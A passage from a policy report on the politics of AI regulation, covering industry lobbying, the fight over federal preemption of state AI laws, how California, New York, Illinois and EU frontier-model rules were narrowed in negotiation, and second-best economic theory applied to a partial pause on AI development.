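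A winning candidate's views on AI may also have little to do with the win. Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Candidates also don't always adopt their donors' positions. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

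Lobbying totals are even harder to interpret. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that declared spending does not prove a company got what it wanted, and that a filing can name a bill without revealing whether the company supports it. Companies also tend to spend more when they feel threatened, so high spending can accompany defeat. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Amelia Minkin of Issue One, and then lost the vote over state AI laws 99 to 1.

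Lobbying totals leave out some kinds of influence. Huang's personal access to Trump helped Nvidia more than its modest lobbying budget would suggest, and Huang, Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafting and staff time. If they are right, lobbying affects which bills get written and their details, but seldom changes a vote.

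*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributes the lack of binding federal rules to lobbying. She may be right, but a president who opposes regulation and a closely divided Congress would probably have produced much the same result even without lobbying. The spending figures are good evidence of which companies care about federal policy and whom they support, but we can't infer much from them about how a bill would have read without that spending.

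### Why bargaining weakens bills

Opponents need to stop a bill at only one stage. A committee chair can refuse to schedule it, and the 44 Republican senators of 2027 can lose three votes and still block almost any bill. This lets a few legislators in the middle set the terms for their votes.

Opponents also tend to be better organised. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members have little. A pause would interrupt the main business of a few companies, while any reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be spread over everyone, including people abroad who cannot vote. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that 80 percent of American adults told Gallup in 2025 that the government should maintain AI safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. But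 every company above a compute threshold would follow a dispute over it, while few of those adults would.

Legislators depend on those companies for information. Developers know how their models work, what their next training run will cost and which rules they could evade. When House Democrats set up a commission on AI in 2025, they said it would develop expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill would be at risk of capture because many of the people qualified to staff it work for developers or might want to later.

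Large coalitions create another weakness, because their members want different things. The coalition against the AI industry includes people worried about extinction, jobs, children, electricity bills and the power of billionaires. Together they can win elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both defeated Republican incumbents after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. But an opponent of the coalition can satisfy some members and leave the rest without a majority.

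Electricity makes such a deal easy. Residents near a data centre have as much personally at stake as Olson's small groups do, and legislators can meet their demands, for example by making the data centre pay for its own power. Higher power bills would cost a developer far less than a halt to training. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2026 already lists a bill that would shift electricity costs from households to data centre companies, though it does not give Anthropic's position. If Congress passed such a bill along with some money for retraining workers, many members who had campaigned against the AI industry could claim success, and the people worried about catastrophe would lose their most numerous allies. The law would be a redirection, and its supporters could pass it without arguing that dangerous AI is safe.

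Joining the issues can also help a pause, which might never reach the floor of either chamber without electricity and jobs attached. The danger to its supporters is that negotiators will drop the pause late in the process. Supporters could insist on a single bill and refuse to let the popular electricity provisions pass alone, but that would be hard to sustain while voters' power bills were rising.

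### The fight over state laws in 2025

Federal preemption of state AI laws is probably the most valuable thing that supporters of AI rules can offer the industry. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, and only Congress can override state laws outright. The industry's allies first tried to get preemption while offering very little in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have paused lawmaking but not AI development.

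Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but their provisions must concern spending or revenue, so Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. His version of 5 June kept the ban at ten years and let the government withhold $500 million in new broadband and AI infrastructure funding from states that regulated AI, according to Reason. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version. Democrats said the wording also threatened existing broadband grants worth about $42 billion, and some Republicans shared that concern.

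Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Cruz then bargained with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican who opposed it. Over the last weekend of June, they agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws with certain aims, such as protecting children or limiting deepfakes, according to News From The States. Cruz said the deal also protected creative artists, an important group in Tennessee, which has a large music industry.

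Blackburn withdrew from the deal before the vote. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium altogether, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* records.

The opposition was smaller than the vote count suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and after the deal collapsed, other supporters of preemption had little to gain from casting a losing vote. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) quotes a speech in which he insisted that the compromise "would have passed easily". Nobody can check that claim, but it is plausible, since a budget bill needed only 50 senators and the vice president. The exemptions for children and artists were meant to divide a broad coalition by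 satisfying some of its members, and the attempt came within hours of a vote.

### The price of preemption since then

In December 2025 Republican leaders gave up on attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband money. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that early in 2026 the White House and House Republicans considered combining preemption with a package of children's online safety bills. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, summed up the main objection to the 2025 attempt as "you can't preempt something with nothing", in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

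The order also listed state AI laws that a federal law should leave alone: those on child safety, data centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchases and use of AI. The administration was therefore ready to concede the popular issues that could split the coalition opposing it. The list did not include rules about how companies develop dangerous models.

Thierer's objection led to a more serious offer in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI, but could still regulate its use. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the audits and the limit on states would expire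 after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which includes a standby power to suspend a company's AI development. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. California's SB 53 addresses many of the same issues. The FRONTIER Act's wording might still let a state pause large training runs itself, though companies would surely challenge such a law in court.

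After the election Trahan began rewriting the bill without waiting for Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would stay in force and federal law would override only weaker ones. This version would require almost no concession from supporters of strong rules and offer almost nothing to the industry, which wants the strict state laws removed. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and the rewritten bill cannot pass the Senate without Republican votes.

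A bargain that included a pause would need a more generous offer. Supporters could accept full preemption of state rules for frontier developers in return for a federal pause, or for a standby power that an official must use when clear conditions are met. The main danger is that the pause and preemption could last for different lengths of time. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, an unfriendly administration could end the pause within months, while preemption would stay until Congress repealed it. The June draft suggests making both expire on the same day. Even a short freeze has drawbacks, however. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said in a debate that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

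Waiting could give supporters of a pause more bargaining power. Each new state law raises AI companies' costs and makes federal preemption more valuable to them, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. But states are also under pressure to weaken their laws, and each one that does makes preemption less valuable to the industry. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

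### When the industry is right

Bargaining can also improve a bill. Engineers at the companies could quickly explain to a committee why the data centre moratorium would catch university supercomputers and why "deceive humans" is too vague to enforce. Fixing both problems would not make catastrophe more likely. A bill that won Republican votes would also be harder for a later Congress to repeal, and Karnofsky's favourable view of a partial pause depended largely on the pause lasting.

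The industry's case for national rules also has some merit. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said in the same debate that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He added that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses would struggle most with the resulting confusion. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

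But Schruers' best example, contradictory age-verification laws, does not support the preemption in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the act leaves states free to protect minors, so it might do nothing about those laws. It would restrict state rules on frontier developers, but he gave no comparable example of conflict among those rules. His point about definitions is more relevant, but Congress could address it by writing a common definition of a frontier developer and letting states keep the duties they impose on those developers.

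## What did earlier AI bills lose between draft and law?

No national pause bill has gone through the full legislative process. The closest evidence comes from AI safety bills in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, whose successive official versions show what legislators cut and kept. The comparison is indirect because none of these bills was a moratorium. Companies would probably fight a moratorium harder, and its supporters might be less willing to trade away its main provision. The official versions also don't show who wanted each change, though letters, committee reports and officials' explanations provide some of that information.

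### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The 16 April version, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came closer to a pause than the version that passed. It would have barred developers from starting to train a large model while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

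Before training, a developer also had to be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control, and had to write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against such harm. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance and receive annual compliance certificates signed by senior executives under penalty of perjury.

The bill lost its ban on starting a dangerous training run within about two months. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill for a hearing on 18 June, the bill's list of duties no longer included that ban. The bill still banned releasing a model, or using it commercially, if it posed an unreasonable risk. The committee defended the bill by stressing that it "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold". Even the bill's supporters were keen to deny that it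 resembled a moratorium. It is unclear who asked for the training ban to be removed.

The same committee made the bill stricter in other respects. It removed an exemption in the April version that let developers avoid most of the duties by certifying that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. It also proposed compulsory outside audits from 2028 and let the new division update the definition of a covered model.

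On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made many changes. It wanted the state to punish companies before any harm occurred only if they failed to publish and follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, companies should be liable after a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove the references to perjury, drop the requirement that cloud companies check large customers, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents.

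Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so a regulator might enforce the wrong ones. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found it ambiguous in many places when first applying it to a product launch. This is a fair argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against stopping a company whose model is plainly dangerous, as Anthropic partly conceded by making an exception for imminent risks.

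Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes and the reason for each. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he had reason to present the concessions as modest. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and a rule about uniform pricing. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes Wiener as saying that he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders".

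Six days later Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The bill still included the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline, and the attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm occurred. Industry influence is unusually well documented here because dated requests preceded matching amendments, and both the company and the bill's author acknowledged the connection. Others also pressed for changes, and Calvin attributes the end of the pricing rule to startups as well as larger companies.

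### Which of the August changes weakened the bill?

Limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat clearly weakened the bill. A company that skipped its safety tests but caused no harm would pay no penalty unless a prosecutor could show an imminent threat. Tying penalties to harm works best when accidents are frequent and the company can afford to pay for them. A catastrophe might happen only once, and could cost far more than the company owns.

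The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to judge. Calvin calls it a clarification, because courts have long applied reasonable care in negligence cases. But the final text lets a court compare a developer's safety plan with those of its competitors, so a careless developer looks more reasonable if the whole industry is careless.

Developers would also have to record specific tests before release, whereas earlier drafts had required them to name the tests before training. The change was partly sensible, since a training run can last months and may reveal capabilities that nobody thought to test for. But it also removed the strongest safeguard against developers picking easier tests after seeing the results.

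Other August changes strengthened the bill. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of sending them only to the state. Rules for auditors became binding.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the concessions weakened SB 1047 but improved its chances in the Assembly, which passed it 48 to 16. But opposition grew as the concessions accumulated. The Senate approved an earlier version 32 to 1 and the final one 30 to 9, according to the committee's analysis and Wikipedia's article on the act. OpenAI opposed the amended bill (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but wrote that there were "still substantial problems".

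Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. Legislators had added a minimum training cost of $100 million that spring, which spared smaller developers but left the bill more exposed to his objection. A concession that satisfies one opponent can give another, here the governor, a reason to reject the bill.

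### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed those recommendations. The Assembly committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". After the committee approved an earlier version 10 to 0, Wiener narrowed the bill again, according to the committee "to address opposition concerns".

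| Element | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | SB 53, law since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a dangerous training run | Ban | No ban, but a duty of reasonable care before training | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory before training | Compulsory before training | Not compulsory |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Ban | Ban | No ban; developer publishes a report |
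| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | New board and an existing agency | An existing emergency office receives reports |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest penalty on a developer, first violation | 10 percent of development cost, excluding labour | 10 percent of training compute cost, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
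| Models or companies covered | 10^26 operations, or equal performance | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |

The bill that the California State Legislature passed in August 2024 set penalties in proportion to training cost. The developer of a model trained with $1 billion of compute would have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost, though a late draft of SB 53 would have allowed $10 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

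A less visible cut that matters as much narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a rival stole a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell the state until somebody was hurt, and by then the thief might have run or copied the model for months.

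SB 53 also gives the state less power to update its definitions. The April 2024 text covered models that performed as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, however little compute they had used. The version that passed dropped this clause but let an agency revise the compute threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, which the final law replaces with an annual report to the legislature recommending changes. As algorithms improve, a threshold that only a new statute can change will miss more dangerous models, particularly those from companies behind the leaders.

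The committee names opponents whose concerns Wiener was addressing, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, but does not say which request led to each cut. Anthropic supported the bill. Much of SB 53 resembles what the company had proposed in July 2024: developers write their own plans, the state mainly checks that they are honest about following them, and incident reports are due in 15 days. The other half of the proposal was liability for a catastrophe that a poor plan helped cause, which the committee's account of the new law does not mention. California thus accepted the industry's case against enforcement before harm occurs, but did not adopt the extra liability that Anthropic had offered as a substitute for such enforcement.

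Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The change of approach very likely made his signature possible, since the new bill followed advice he had commissioned. The last round of cuts was less clearly necessary. The Senate had passed a fuller version 37 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that senators accepted the narrower one by only 29 to 8. Wiener may still have had good reason to expect audits or higher penalties to bring a second veto.

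### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it would not have stopped them from training one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, on the understanding that legislators would pass amendments she had negotiated with their leaders. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026.

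| Element | Version passed in June 2025 | After the amendments of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developer publishes a report before release |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers with the main duties | Those above a compute-cost threshold | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
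| Oversight | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The public record shows that Governor Hochul asked for the changes to New York's bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum in which she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". What companies told her beforehand is less certain. The National Law Review points out that she signed the act days after President Trump's order against state AI laws. A law that matched California's was easier to defend against the charge that every state was making its own rules.

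Her stated reason explains some of the changes better than others. The new coverage test is more specific, as she wanted, because revenue is easier to check than the cost of compute. But it also lets some frontier developers avoid the main duties. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a model as dangerous as any other developer's and still have less than $500 million in revenue. The original test would have covered that laboratory because of its spending on training.

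"Unreasonable risk" is vague, and a developer could not be sure in advance which releases the state would consider illegal. Legislators could have defined the risk or named the tests a model must pass, but they deleted the ban instead. They also cut every penalty by nine-tenths, which does not make the law more specific. The reduced penalties, listed in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, are close to California's, which suggests that Hochul wanted uniformity at least as much as clarity.

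The start date moved back by more than nine months, during which developers could release several generations of models without meeting the act's duties. A delayed start would weaken a pause more than it would weaken a reporting law, because companies could rush to finish their largest training runs before the prohibition took effect.

New York also kept or gained provisions that California lacks. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* cites the 72-hour deadline and the new office, which developers fund through fees. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the duty to have a safety plan as still the core of the law. The office matters because it can make rules and because, with a steady income and its own staff, it may later notice problems that a busy attorney general would miss. It emerged from the same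 negotiations that removed the release ban, whereas California legislators had removed their specialist regulator to reduce opposition.

### Illinois restores the audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of it follows the laws of California and New York, but large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

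Ten months earlier, California's legislature had tried to win over opponents by dropping an audit requirement that would not have begun until 2030. Illinois made a similar requirement law, with audits beginning on 1 January 2028. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a vendor's summary of the law, reports that the Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0.

The Illinois audit has a narrow purpose. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors confirm that a company complies with its own standards. A developer can therefore pass by following a weak plan. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked compliance with duties set by the state, including the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe. Illinois restored outside audits without restoring a state standard for auditors to apply. The audit still makes a published plan worth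 more, because a company that ignores its promises now risks being exposed by an auditor and not only by an employee.

SB 315 also bars cities and counties from regulating AI. Supporters of AI rules therefore gained an audit requirement but lost the chance of stricter local laws, although few cities could have regulated a frontier developer anyway. One stronger law after two rounds of cuts doesn't establish that weak laws tend to grow stronger, but it does show that a provision cut in one state can still become law in another. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate everywhere. If so, the strictest provision in any of the three will affect how these companies behave in all fifty states.

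### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

In 2023 the European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated the AI Act. The European Commission, which had proposed the act in 2021, also took part. The hardest dispute concerned foundation models, which developers train on broad data and other companies adapt to many uses. Parliament wanted every developer of such a model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. By autumn the negotiators were working on a tiered version, with stricter duties for more powerful models.

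In November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules of this kind. Euractiv (2023) obtained their joint paper, which asked for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that, under the proposal, companies would publish data sheets on their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. The law would regulate how people used AI and leave the underlying models to the codes of conduct.

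| Element | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Joint paper of three governments, November 2023 | Law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | None directly; the law covers uses | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk |
| Reducing risk | Duty on every developer | Code of conduct | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic-risk models |
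| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The paper shows what the three governments wanted, but their motives are open to interpretation. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) plausibly attributes their change of mind to pressure from domestic AI companies. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha both built foundation models and had argued against strict rules. The governments may also have believed that Europe needed successful AI companies of its own for reasons beyond those firms' profits.

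The final law is narrower than Parliament's text because only developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. Part of that change is a clarification, since few people feared a catastrophe from a small translation model, and the threshold of 10^25 operations lets most developers know in advance whether the heavier duties are likely to apply. The law is still much stronger than what the three governments had asked for. Taylor Wessing had warned that their reversal could endanger the whole act, and reported that the Commission answered with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. Given that danger, the narrowing probably helped the act pass.

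The final law also contains a power that the American state laws lack. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine developers that refuse. The power does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally. But it lets the Commission stop a model's distribution before a catastrophe, and it survived negotiations in which three of the largest member states opposed binding rules altogether.

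### Two years later, the Omnibus

Opponents of a law can keep bargaining after it passes. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, publicly asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act's main duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive settings such as hiring, education, policing and medical devices. That November the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, which enacted the delay, came into force on 27 July 2026.

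| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, for example in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, for example medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the stated aims as reducing the burden on companies and dealing with acknowledged problems in applying the act. The technical standards explaining how to comply were indeed late. But officials had known of the August 2026 deadline for two years, and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the postponement appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before that deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that their slower competitors could put off spending.

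The delay weakened the act's protection of job applicants, students and patients for 12 to 16 months. It had little effect on the rules about catastrophe, because the duties on general-purpose models kept their dates. The companies that wrote in 2025 therefore got part of what they asked for. The Omnibus also prohibited more uses of AI and gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

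The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk duties once the standards were ready, with a final date as a backstop. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Negotiators of a pause might likewise replace a condition, such as adequate safety rules, with a date.

### What legislators removed and what they kept

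American state legislators most consistently removed powers to stop a company before it did harm. California dropped the ban on starting dangerous training runs from its bill in the spring of 2024, then dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and the shutdown requirement in the move to SB 53. New York dropped its release ban in 2026. Both states cut penalties to a tenth of an earlier figure. California, New York and Illinois now reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California also dropped its audit requirement, and Illinois later adopted a weaker one.

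Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents survived almost everywhere, and California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. These duties cost large companies little, and many had already promised to do much the same voluntarily. CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, appears in every version of both California bills, and nobody in the industry had much reason to oppose it.

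A pause is almost entirely the kind of provision that legislators removed. If Congress treated the Sanders and Casar bill as California treated SB 1047, the department, the reporting duties and some research money might survive in some form, while the halt to training disappeared. The result would be a transparency law rather than a partial pause. The state cases are not independent, however, because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. Legislators also settled most of these texts before the AI incidents of summer 2026 made the danger easier to see.

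The European case suggests that a power to stop AI models might survive bargaining if its use is discretionary. The Commission's power to withdraw a model binds nobody until an official uses it, so companies have less reason to fight it than to fight a ban that applies as soon as the law takes effect. The standby suspension power in the FRONTIER Act has the same advantage, and of the pause-like measures before Congress, it is the most likely to survive bargaining intact.

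## When is an imperfect rule worse than no rule?

A pause reached through political compromise will probably have gaps. Economists have studied since the 1950s whether a remedy with gaps still helps, mostly for tariffs, taxes and pollution, and have found no general answer. An imperfect rule is worse than none if it shifts enough of the restricted activity to more dangerous actors, or if people trust it so much that they drop other protections.

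### The theory of the second best

Economists describe an ideal economy by a list of conditions, for example that the price of every good equals the cost of making one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theorem of the second best, which states that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions, meeting the rest is in general no longer desirable. Until then, most economists had assumed that meeting any one condition was an improvement, even if the economy failed to meet others. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the article seems to have shocked the profession.

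Suppose a company is the only seller of a chemical. Each unit costs $4 to make and does $2 of damage to a river. The first unit is worth almost $20 to buyers, and each further unit is worth $1 less than the one before. Counting the damage, the company ought to sell 14 units, when buyers value another unit at $6. It sells only 8, because selling more would mean lowering the price for everyone.

The textbook remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the damage. If each unit of a chemical does $2 of damage and many sellers compete, a $2 tax raises the total benefit to society (what the chemical is worth to buyers, minus production costs and damage) from $96 to $98. With a single seller, the same tax lowers the benefit from $80 to $73.50, because the monopoly was already keeping sales, and therefore pollution, below the ideal level, and the tax cuts sales further, from 8 units to 7. But if each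 unit did $13 of damage, a $13 tax on the monopolist would raise the total benefit from -$8 to about $3.40.

*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey 2007) restates the tariff example from the 1956 article. A country makes one good, imports two others and taxes both imports equally, so people buy too much of the home product. If the government cannot change one tariff, whether it should cut the other depends on how people use the goods. If the home product is bread and the imports are butter and rice, cheaper butter makes people buy more bread, which they already buy too much of, so cutting the butter tariff does harm. If the imports were pasta and rice, and people ate all three foods in place of one another, a partial cut in the pasta tariff would help.

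### What the theorem leaves open

Neither example shows that partial remedies usually fail. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the theorem has little bearing on whether to get as close as possible to an ideal. The theorem concerns the ratios between things that trade off, and it applies only when those things interact. Wiens (2019), whose work Schwarz discusses, extends it beyond economics. Lipsey accepts that the problem disappears when two parts of an economy do not affect each other, though he knows of few, if any, real cases.

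For AI, this means a partial pause would always reduce the danger if the risks from each country's developers simply added up and no developer reacted to what the others did. The case against a partial pause therefore depends on how the developers it leaves out would respond. Researchers have tried to predict that response with models of AI races.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to restore a presumption in favour of partial remedies. As Turnovsky explains in *Theory of Second Best*, Ng advised policymakers with too little information to correct the problems they know about and leave the other conditions as they would be in the ideal. His argument assumes that the harm from a policy grows faster the further it departs from the ideal, so a wrong guess does more harm than a right guess does good. Lipsey replies that harm need not grow this way. In a version of his own tariff example, the growth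 in harm speeds up at first and then slows as the tariff rises.

Lipsey rejects every general rule for partial improvements that he reviews, including the rule that a little of a helpful policy is always better than none. He still thinks economists can give useful advice about a particular measure if its goal is narrow and they can estimate its direct effects and the most obvious indirect ones. His examples include finding the cheapest way to cut harmful emissions by a fixed amount. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, repeats that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context. A partial AI pause is easier to assess in one respect, because reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is a narrower goal than maximising everyone's welfare, but its indirect effects are much harder to measure than those of a pollution rule.

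### A break-even condition

The most obvious indirect effect of a pause is that some of the work moves elsewhere. The condition below is this report's own illustration and does not come from a published model.

Suppose a pause stops an amount D of AI development, each unit of which carried a risk r. The pause removes a risk of r × D. If a share s of that work reappears elsewhere, and each unit is k times as risky there, the move adds a risk of s × k × r × D. The total risk therefore changes by

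r × D × (s × k − 1)

and rises only when s × k is greater than 1.

If a fifth of the work moves (s = 0.2) and becomes three times as risky (k = 3), it adds back 60 percent of the risk the pause removed (s × k = 0.6), so total risk still falls. If half the work moves (s = 0.5) and becomes three times as risky, it adds back 150 percent (s × k = 1.5), so total risk rises by half of what the pause removed. If only a tenth of the work moves, it has to become more than ten times as risky before the pause raises total risk.

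The share s includes only work that happens because of the pause. If an American pause left a Chinese laboratory's plans unchanged, that laboratory's work would add nothing to s, even if it overtook the Americans. s would include only the extra work the laboratory did because the pause brought it more researchers, chips, customers or government money.

The condition leaves out several factors. It treats work that developers postpone until after the pause as work that never happens. It also ignores the possibility that a follower may slow down when the leader stops producing ideas to copy. Safety researchers could use the extra time to make all later development less risky, or they could lose access to the new models they need to study. Other governments might copy the pause or see it as a chance to catch up.

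One more term, b, can represent the net risk that all of these omitted effects remove, as a fraction of r × D. The pause then raises total risk only when s × k is greater than 1 + b. In the harmful case above, where s × k is 1.5, the pause would still lower risk if b were more than 0.5. In the favourable case, it would raise risk if b were below −0.4, for example because a surge of development after the pause outweighed everything gained during it.

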